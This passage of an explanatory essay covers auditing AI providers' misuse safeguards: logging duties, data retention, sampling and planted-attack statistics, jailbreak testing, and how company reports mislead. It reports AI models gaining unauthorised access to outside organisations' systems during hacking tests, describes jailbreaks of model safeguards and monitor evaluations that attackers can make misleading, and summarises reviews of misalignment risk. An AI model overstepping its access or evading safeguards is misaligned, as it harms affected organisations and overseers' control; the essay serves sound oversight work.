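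| Our safeguards haven't weakened | Versions of filters and settings | The engineers' release system | Which filter ran on which day, and who changed it | Whether that filter worked |
| Our safeguards withstand attack | Results of safeguard tests | The steward's own testers or outside ones | How the safeguards did against the attacks that the testers tried | Every other attack |

No single record is conclusive, but auditors can cross-check records made by different people. For example, they can compare live accounts with admission files, and match incident reports against expulsions to see whether confirmed misuse led to anyone losing access.

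A history of settings can also explain unusual numbers elsewhere. If the steward's reviewers made the monitor less sensitive, as in the earlier example, its flags would drop from 1,138 a month to 584. An auditor who sees flags fall by about half while the number of sessions stays level can ask about the settings from the week the drop began.

Records of human overrides are the easiest of these to keep badly. A log might show that a reviewer cleared a flag at 10:42, but not whether the reviewer opened the session. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors miss the failures that matter most when people and AI systems work together, such as confusion over who was responsible for a decision. The steward could narrow this gap with little effort by recording how long each session stayed open on the reviewer's screen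 and asking for a one-sentence reason. If a session takes half an hour to read, a reviewer who clears 60 flags in a morning cannot have read them all.

### What European law requires in logs

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this record-keeping. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and help providers and the organisations using the system monitor its operation.

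Article 12 prescribes exact contents for only one group, systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must include at least:

- the start and end time of each use
- the database against which the system checked its input
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

A separate provision requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

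The Act classes as "high-risk" the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. An AI system can also count as high-risk if it is part of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duties on both groups. Article 12 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

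The hypothetical steward's model would probably not be covered even then, because finding software flaws is not on the Annex III list and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A member that built the model into a tool for screening job applicants would have to keep logs of the tool, but the logs would be meant to detect faults in the tool rather than malicious users.

Still, the list for biometric systems is a good template. A steward could record when each session began and ended, which version of the filter checked it, what content triggered a flag, and who reviewed it. These four items would support half the rows in the table.

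The 2026 changes also let the EU's AI Office order operators of the systems it supervises directly to keep all the data and documents the office considers necessary for judging compliance. This power may be more useful to auditors, because it could stop a company from deleting evidence on its usual schedule, which is often much shorter than six months. The office can also appoint independent auditors and fine companies that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

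### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to its developer guide. Approved customers can opt out, and businesses with confidential data often do.

Providers can still check each request as it arrives and then discard it, but that misses misuse that only becomes visible across many requests. For this reason Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models on 9 June 2026, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. OpenAI then offered its customers a way to keep zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two policies as a contrast between rivals, but Anthropic has since announced a similar system, and the choice for customers now looks like this:

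| Arrangement | Where session content goes | What an auditor could read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | Recent sessions |
| Anthropic, default for Mythos-class models | Anthropic's logs, for at least 30 days | Recent sessions |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nowhere, once the model has answered | No content |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | The category and severity of alerts; content only if the customer agrees |
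| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's computers, closed to human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise | No content |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI keeps what its filters flag | Flagged sessions only |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud storage, if the customer chooses | Content only if the customer agrees |

OpenAI makes one exception in every arrangement, for images that may show child sexual abuse. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as of November the company was also letting some customers use its Fable models with no retention until the new safeguards are ready. This exception doesn't extend to the restricted Mythos models.

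Suppose ten of the steward's 50 members have zero retention. They account for about 210,000 sessions a month, and if the 100 misuse sessions are spread evenly, 20 of them are among those sessions. An auditor who reads only stored sessions cannot find those 20. The auditor's report should give the share of sessions that left no content behind, because readers would otherwise assume that the findings cover all 50 members.

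Several other kinds of evidence can partly fill the gap. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's related sessions and gives the company only the type and severity of the activity. These signals would let the steward count flags by member and notice a member with far too many, although the steward's staff could not read the sessions. They would help much less against an intruder who spread the work over all 50 members, because they omit the targets and tools the steward would need to compare.

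An auditor can also open a test account with the same zero-retention settings, run simulated attacks from it and see whether the signals arrive. This tests the monitor without exposing any customer's data. To examine actual sessions, the auditor would have to ask the members for their records. The steward should make this access a condition of membership, since a member with something to hide will refuse a voluntary request. The steward can compare the number of sessions a member hands over with the number billed, which would reveal crude deletions.

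In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that encryption and hardware attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Attestation is signed proof from a computer's hardware of which software it is running, so an auditor could examine the monitoring software once and then confirm that the same software runs on every session. Tetali lists several unsolved difficulties, including software updates, appeals and what happens after an incident.

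Who receives an alert matters as much as who holds the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a new system that sends alerts directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. That is sensible when an outsider has stolen the customer's passwords, because the customer wants to catch the thief. But if an employee is responsible, the customer may prefer to handle the matter quietly, and if that employee works on the security team, the alert may go to the person who caused it. The hypothetical steward would do better to send every serious alert to the member and keep a copy of its category and severity.

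With 30-day retention, an auditor who arrives in December can read only the last month's sessions, or 8% of the about 12.6 million that the steward handles in a year. Anthropic keeps flagged content for longer, which helps investigators. But nearly all the records older than 30 days are then ones the monitor caught, so nobody can use them to find what it missed. The steward could avoid this by setting aside an encrypted random sample of sessions every month for the auditor alone.

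### Reading a random sample

Suppose the auditor picks 3,000 of the month's 1,048,576 sessions at random and reads them all. The chance that they include at least one of the 100 misuse sessions is one minus the chance that every pick misses:

1 − (1 − 100/1,048,576)^3,000 ≈ 25%

Three times out of four, then, even an auditor who never makes a mistake will find nothing. A clean sample does set an upper limit on misuse. If a share p of all sessions were misuse, the chance of n clean picks in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The auditor works out which p would make that chance only 5%, because with any larger share the sample would very probably have contained a case:

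(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 sessions the limit is 0.1%, or about 1,000 sessions a month. "We read 3,000 sessions and found no misuse" is therefore compatible with ten times as much misuse as the steward really has. To get a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100 cases, the auditor has to solve the first formula for the sample size (ln is the natural logarithm):

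n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 100/1,048,576) ≈ 31,000

The table shows what this would cost at half an hour per session.

| Sessions read | Chance of including at least one misuse session | Most misuse that a clean sample still allows | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 25% | about 1,050 sessions a month | 1,500 hours |
| 10,000 | 61% | about 315 | 5,000 hours |
| 31,000 | 95% | about 100 | 15,500 hours |

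Reading the sessions in the last row would take about 110 people a month, assuming they recognise misuse whenever they see it. If they recognise it only 80% of the time, they need to read about 39,000 sessions.

An auditor could instead have an AI model read the sessions, which may be the only acceptable way to review sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-powered analysis for information that a company cannot share directly. The model could process all million sessions, but it would in effect be a second monitor with its own false alarms and blind spots, and people would still have to read what it flagged.

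An auditor is much more likely to find misuse by sampling from groups of sessions where it is concentrated. Suppose the steward's reviewers wrongly cleared ten of the 90 real flags. Those ten are among 1,058 cleared flags, and re-reading 300 of them at random would take 150 hours and give the auditor about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The auditor can also use the members' written scopes to choose sessions. If 20,000 sessions a month touched a system outside the member's scope, and 80 of the 100 misuse sessions were among them, a random sample of about 740 from that group would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the sample contained no misuse, the auditor would have to state that the result applies only to those 20,000 sessions.

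The ten sessions that the monitor never flagged are much harder to find. They are unmarked among more than a million others, so the auditor would have to read roughly 270,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding even one.

Random samples are much better for checking routine controls than for hunting rare misuse. If the steward claims that its log ties every session to a named person, 3,000 clean sessions show that the claim fails in fewer than about one session in a thousand. This is the check that could have exposed the outsiders who used Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. The auditor should pick the session numbers, after the steward has fixed the log for that month, and record how the picks were made so that a second auditor can draw the same sample. (Whether the log itself is complete and unaltered needs separate proof.)

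### Planting test cases

Because real misuse is rare, an auditor can learn more about the monitor by adding simulated misuse. The auditor opens ordinary accounts, behaves as a malicious user would, and attacks only computers the auditor owns. The auditor then compares the planted sessions with those the monitor flagged.

Suppose the monitor flags 180 of 200 planted cases, which is 90%. Another 200 cases might have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor should report a range. One standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of cases n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

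(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 200, the range is about 85% to 93%. If the steward has claimed a catch rate of at least 90%, this result is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it. The monitor would have to catch at least 189 of the 200 for the bottom of the range to exceed 90%.

The range accounts only for sampling error, and only for the kinds of misuse the auditor planted. Suppose the 200 cases consisted of 50 each of four kinds, and the monitor caught every case of three kinds but only 30 of the fourth, for the same total of 180. If real attackers mostly attempt the fourth kind, the monitor will catch closer to 60% of real misuse. An auditor should therefore publish the rate for each kind as well as the total, or at least give the separate rates to the steward if publishing them would show attackers which kinds the monitor often misses.

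The choice of attacks can also spoil a test in less obvious ways. AISI's November 2026 case study, *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, found that this choice alone can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable. A steward that writes its own test cases will tend to plant attacks it already knows about and built the monitor to catch. The AEF-1 rule that evaluators choose their own methods therefore seems essential for planted cases.

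Planted cases can test people as well as software. If the reviewers don't know about the planted cases, the auditor can see how they handle the ones the software flags. For example, reviewers who are used to false alarms might dismiss 27 of the 180 flagged cases as honest work. The steward would then have acted on 153 of the 200 planted cases, or 76.5%, which is the figure outsiders should care about. A few senior people at the steward need to know about the test so that they can stop anyone from calling the police and remove the planted cases from the month's statistics. Otherwise the steward would count 153 imitation cases as confirmed misuse.

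A catch rate also gives a rough count of real misuse. If a monitor catches 90% of misuse and reviewers confirm 90 of the cases it caught, there were about 90 / 0.9 = 100 cases in total. But if the true catch rate for real attackers is 60%, the same 90 confirmed cases imply a total of about 150.

### Estimating what everyone missed

An independent second source of reports avoids some of this dependence on invented attacks. Suppose that in the same month victims or their security firms report 40 break-ins that investigators trace to the steward's model, and that the monitor had already flagged 36 of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The monitor caught 36 of the 40 cases that the victims found, or 90%. If it did equally well on the rest, then its own 90 cases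 are 90% of the total:

(90 × 40) / 36 = 100

The two channels together detected 90 + 40 − 36 = 94 different cases, so about six went undetected by both. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimate by about eight in either direction.

Here the estimate matches the truth because the two channels are independent, so a victim is no more likely to notice a case that the monitor catches than any other case. Real channels are rarely independent. A clumsy attacker who crashes a hospital's servers will trip the monitor and alarm the hospital, while a careful one who copies a few files will probably do neither.

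Suppose there were another 100 quiet thefts that no monitor flagged and no victim noticed. The three numbers would still be 90, 40 and 36, so the estimate would still be 100, when the true total was 200. Detecting a few of the quiet thefts would not help much. If the monitor flagged 20 of them, victims reported five, and one was on both lists, the estimate would be (110 × 45) / 37 ≈ 134, far below 200. Both channels find the same easy cases, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. An auditor should present the result as a minimum unless there is good reason to think the channels are independent.

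Other mistakes push the estimate too high. If the monitor blocks an attack early, there is no damage for a victim to report, and the overlap shrinks. Investigators may also fail to connect a break-in with the session behind it. If they matched only 30 of the 36, the estimate would rise to 120. Short retention makes this likely. If a company discovers a March break-in in August, but the steward deleted the session in April, investigators can't match the two.

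The same issue arises when companies combine safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends layering imperfect safeguards that fail independently of one another. An auditor can test for this independence by checking whether the planted cases that get past the filter also get past the monitor. If they do, the monitor adds little protection.

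### Published tests of safeguards

Most published evidence concerns whether safeguards hold up under attack, the last row of the table. Testers usually look for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of harmful requests, while a task-specific one works on a single kind.

Anthropic published one of the larger tests when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, in which it offered the public rewards for jailbreaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards. About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak and two task-specific ones, both on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses, according to SC Media. A private reward scheme drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks. The testing firm 10a Labs also spent 20 hours trying and failing to get ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's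 files, out of an older model, Opus 4.8, fitted with Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concluded that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Hours are a fairer measure of the testing than the 100,000 attempts, which averaged 36 seconds each and many of which were probably variations on a few ideas. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours means that the rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours, or one in about 330. At that rate, ten people working full time for a month, or 1,400 hours in total, would find about four. This estimate assumes that attackers are about as skilled as the people who tried for the rewards, and a hostile state's attackers would probably be more skilled. The 20-hour test adds little, because by the same rule its result is compatible with one success every seven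 hours.

Within days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon's researchers had reported a way past its safeguards and the government had restricted the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outside hacker also claimed a jailbreak, which Anthropic said was not a real one. They had no agreed definition of a jailbreak with which to settle the dispute.

After the model returned, Anthropic proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks. The draft sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and Fable 5's filters aim to block the two more dangerous ones. As a safety margin, they also block many harmless requests that look borderline, so letting one of those through is a much smaller failure than letting through a request for ransomware. The draft grades each jailbreak from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below.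 The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do scores 0, regardless of its other properties. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. The score is a reasonable measure of danger but a poor measure of whether safeguards are improving, because a company's scores get better whenever its competitors' models catch up, even if its own filters stay the same. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which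 does not rule out less severe ones. A reader would want the number of jailbreaks found at every severity level and the hours spent testing.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure is more precise the more requests the set contained. If there were 200, the true rate could be anywhere from 87% to 95%. Someone who can keep trying also has a better chance than the 8.5% failure rate suggests, because at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 59% of the time. In practice attempts are not independent, and the model's refusals are only one layer of protection. OpenAI also runs filters and watches risky accounts more closely.

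The time needed to get around safeguards is perhaps the most informative measure, because it shows how much work an attacker has to do. In 2025 AISI's testers got around the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models, as Computer Weekly reported. AISI also found dozens of vulnerabilities that year while testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse, and worked with the companies to fix such problems.

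These results are hard to compare because one company counts jailbreaks per campaign, another counts refusals, and AISI counts hours. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* objects that companies often set the scope of their own tests, and argues for standard tests run the same way on every model. Its example, BioTIER, checks that a model refuses dangerous biology requests, even disguised ones, and still answers harmless ones. SecureBio earns part of its income from such evaluations, but the second check is a good idea for cybersecurity as well. Without it, a steward could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and its 50 members would have no reason to use it.

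## How self-reported and privately held records mislead

An auditor can ask to see the records behind a published figure, but most other people have only the figure. The organisation that published it decided what to count, when to publish and who could check. Such a report can mislead in six ways, each of which can result from deceit or an honest mistake. The table shows how they might arise at the hypothetical steward.

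| Weakness | What the steward does | Honest explanation | Dishonest explanation | Sign an outsider can notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to report | Describes its three most dramatic expulsions | Those cases teach the most | The other cases would show how slow it was | Cases without totals |
| Leaving events out | Publishes a list of incidents with one missing | Nobody found it | Somebody decided not to mention it | Another record of the same event contains more |
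| Changing records later | Produces a March log in May that differs from the April copy | Engineers moved the logs to a new system | Somebody removed an entry | Two copies disagree, or an edit has no date or reason |
| Defining terms favourably | Counts only confirmed break-ins as misuse | Those are the only certain cases | The number is smaller | A missing definition, or one that has changed |
| Letting a report go stale | Still advertises a 90% catch rate after making the monitor less sensitive | Nobody updated the page | The new figure is worse | Old dates and old version names |
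| Refusing inspection | Withholds ten members' sessions from the auditor | It promised those members privacy | One of them is behind the misuse | The refusal covers the records that the claim depends on |

### Choosing what to report

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

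The Russian operators used ChatGPT to draft their internal reports, so OpenAI could read what they thought they were achieving. Probably nobody outside the company could have described their work so fully. But OpenAI could describe only the campaigns it had caught, and outsiders cannot learn from its report how many it missed.

Counting the cases doesn't solve this, because the published counts can be the same whether the situation got much worse or much better. Suppose the hypothetical steward announces that it confirmed 90 misuse sessions in a month, and a year later announces 180. Misuse may have doubled from 100 sessions to 200 while the monitor kept catching 90% of it. Or there may have been 200 misuse sessions in both months, and the monitor improved from catching 45% of them to 90%.

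OpenAI called the Russian campaign the most complex attempt to run a front organisation that it had disrupted in two and a half years, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. That comparison covers only campaigns OpenAI caught, so it would miss a better-hidden one. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved. It also could not corroborate everything in the operators' internal reports, because the operators often exaggerated. They had even asked the model to find incidents they could falsely take credit for. Even a complete log can therefore contain false statements written by users.

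The Iranian operators' articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. If the operators used ChatGPT from the start, OpenAI took more than a year to stop them. A misuse report is much more informative if it includes the start date of the misuse, how much traffic the company searched, and whether its own monitoring or an outside tip exposed the case. Without any of these details, the report is best treated as a set of examples. Estimating how many cases were missed requires planted tests or comparison with victims' reports.

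### Leaving events out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Because its sensors did not detect her underneath, it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees left out the dragging when they summarised the crash on a video call the next morning with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties stopped the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the rules specifically required it to cover what happened after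 the crash. Cruise gave the regulator the full video the same day, but it did not correct its written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

The regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, according to the news story *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. In November the company admitted that it had provided a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. In return prosecutors deferred the charge, which they could revive if Cruise broke the agreement within three years. The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, but the collision had already derailed the parent company's ambitions for self-driving cars by January 2024, as Liedtke (2024) reported.

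From the day after the crash, the regulator held a written account and a video that did not match, and anyone who watched the whole video could have seen the discrepancy. An outsider who receives a summary should therefore also ask for the raw record and compare the two. At the hypothetical steward, the outsider would compare the incident report with the session log.

Anthropic made an omission in July 2026 that looks much more innocent. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The tests should have had no internet connection, but somebody had set them up wrongly. No person misused the models, so these cases concern record-keeping more than misuse. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet.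 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found another set in which models had internet access, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many, and found nothing else as serious. An outsider could have questioned the July search from its description alone. A company that searches only where it believes something could have happened will miss anything that happened elsewhere. It should therefore explain how it chose which records to search.

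The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on a security blog, describes an omission more directly related to misuse. Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. It therefore raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, although the new rating was still no higher than "low". Readers of the earlier report could not have spotted the gap because its writers did not know about it. Sending a test request through the filters every week might have exposed it within days. Outsiders can at least ask when a safeguard was last tested, and on which products.

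### Changing records and promises later

In April 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her companion. The car sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. When the victims' lawyers asked for the record, Tesla said it could not find it. A specialist working for the victims recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla then located its copy. The company's lawyers admitted clumsiness but denied hiding anything.

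In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. That verdict was about the crash and Autopilot, so it doesn't settle whether Tesla acted dishonestly over the data. Either way, the victims' side got the record only because it had the wrecked car and could examine it. A user's computer rarely holds an equivalent copy of what happened on an AI provider's servers. An outsider's best clue is a record that ought to exist, given how the system works, and that the company says it cannot find. (Technical methods can make missing or altered entries detectable.)

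Changes to published reports are easier to follow if somebody keeps the earlier version, as METR did when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic planned to revise the text in response, so METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one anticipating the changes, and recommended the original to readers. Without the first review, readers of the corrected report could not tell that it had needed correcting.

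A company can also change the promises its records are judged against without altering the records themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the third version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change its contents at any time, and argues that adopting it broke promises people had relied on. The critic Nathan Calvin objects that the new version drops the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility. He may be right that rigid rules suit a fast-moving technology badly, but a company that rewrites its rules can comply with them every year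 and still become less careful. Outsiders should therefore compare its conduct with the version in force when it made the promise.

Even unchanged promises can be hard to check. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 AI companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House, using only the companies' public disclosures. The average company earned little more than half the available marks, and 11 of the 16 got none for protecting their models' weights. Some of those 11 may have had excellent security that they did not describe. The scores measure what companies disclose, which is a poor guide to what they do when they have good reasons for secrecy.

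### Defining terms favourably

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

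The public statement was probably sincere, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A claim that a quantity falls below a threshold is therefore not much use without the estimate and its margin of error, and the lack of either is a warning sign.

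Thresholds can also change between reports. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, both adopted since the previous report. The new thresholds may well be better, but readers comparing the February and August ratings need to check that the same rating still means the same level of danger.

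Surveys also need a rule for counting missing answers. In the February report, Anthropic summarised a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The same mistake could hide a lot of misuse from the hypothetical steward. Suppose it asks its 50 members whether any employee has misused the model, and 30 answer no while 20 do not reply. If the steward counts silence as a no, it can announce that all 50 members are clean, even though up to 20 of them (40%) could have had misuse. The silent members may also be the ones with most to hide.

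Anthropic's account of the hacking-test incidents shows how a description can mislead. Calvin criticised the company for a letter to Congress in which it called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence that its models had misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the statement back, and Amodei accepted that the letter could have been handled better. The misconfiguration was real, but it explains only how the models got onto the internet, not what they did there. When a report names a cause, an outsider can check whether it accounts for every step of the event.

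### Letting a report go stale

Anthropic published its report in mid-August, and METR's review covers the models that existed on 15 July. The company aims to publish these reports every three to six months. If the next one takes six months, the evidence will be seven months old when it appears. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months.

The statement about research speed may have gone out of date even sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company again about two months after the August report. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. The August statement may have been true when Anthropic wrote it, but anyone who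 quoted it in November would have been relying on outdated information.

A report written in good faith can still mislead once it is out of date. Readers can easily check its age by comparing today's date with the end of the period it covers, not its publication date, and by comparing the models it names with those now in use. Changes to safeguards are harder to see from outside, because a company can alter a filter without renaming the model.

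### A public report beside its private version

Outsiders seldom learn how much more a company's unpublished material would tell them. METR's October 2026 review of another part of Anthropic's August report, which concerns misalignment rather than misuse by customers, allows a comparison. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made small changes after the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

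Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

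The difference in reasons matters because the models are improving. Anthropic argues in the report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that serious misalignment is unlikely, and that its monitoring and other measures would probably limit the harm. If a reviewer is convinced mainly by the argument about abilities, each more capable model weakens the case for the rating, even if Anthropic publishes the same one again.

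The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would have learned the right rating but trusted the monitoring too much. Something similar could easily happen with misuse. The hypothetical steward could truthfully publish a 90% catch rate while withholding details of the ten sessions that got through. If all ten used the same trick, a careful reader who knew this would be more worried by it than reassured by the catch rate.

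METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. Anthropic had shared an unredacted version with METR for the review. In the February review of automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. This suggests that when a company reaches a correct conclusion, that is weak evidence that its methods would catch an incorrect one, though it does not suggest that Anthropic was lying.

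### Refusing inspection

Anthropic gave METR more access for the assessment of research speed, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. This was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. Readers saw much less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

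Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. That reason is plausible, since a faster race would increase the risk METR was studying. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to take METR's word for the evidence it could not discuss, but they knew how much of it there was.

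Most outside evaluators work under similar limits. Their contracts with the companies are rarely public, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so readers often cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding.

When a party withholds evidence it controls, a judge or jury may assume that the evidence would have hurt that party. Courts call this standard response an adverse inference. An auditor can reason the same way. If the hypothetical steward will not show the sessions of ten members, the auditor should report that the steward's claim about all 50 has failed, rather than pass the other 40 without mentioning the gap.

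How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent organisations refuse. Suppose that 20% of stewards have something to hide and that 60% of them refuse inspection. Of the rest, 20% also refuse, for reasons such as customers' privacy. The chance that a steward that refuses has something to hide is then

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%

so it is more likely to be innocent. Now suppose the auditor first offers a way around the honest objections, such as reading the records on the steward's premises or asking the members for consent. If only 2% of innocent stewards still refuse, and those with something to hide refuse as often as before, the chance rises to

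(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 88%

The rates are invented, but they show why an auditor should offer an alternative before holding a refusal against anyone. Even then, a refusal justifies finding that a claim lacks support, but seldom that misuse took place. Similarly, an American federal judge may not tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable unless the party that should have kept them meant to deprive the other side of them. An auditor can withhold approval without proof of intent, because withholding approval is not a punishment.

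An auditor who depends on the company, as Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants, may be afraid to draw the inference. The contract should therefore specify in advance which records the auditor needs, how to handle a legitimate objection, and what the report will say if the company refuses access.

### Telling deceit from error

Cruise and Anthropic both published accounts that left out an event, but they behaved differently once they had the facts. Cruise had the video on the day it filed its written report, and did not correct the account ten days later. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, notified the affected organisations, widened its search and published the result on 9 September. What an organisation does after it learns of a mistake is probably the best evidence of intent that outsiders can get, though they usually have only the organisation's word for when it learned.

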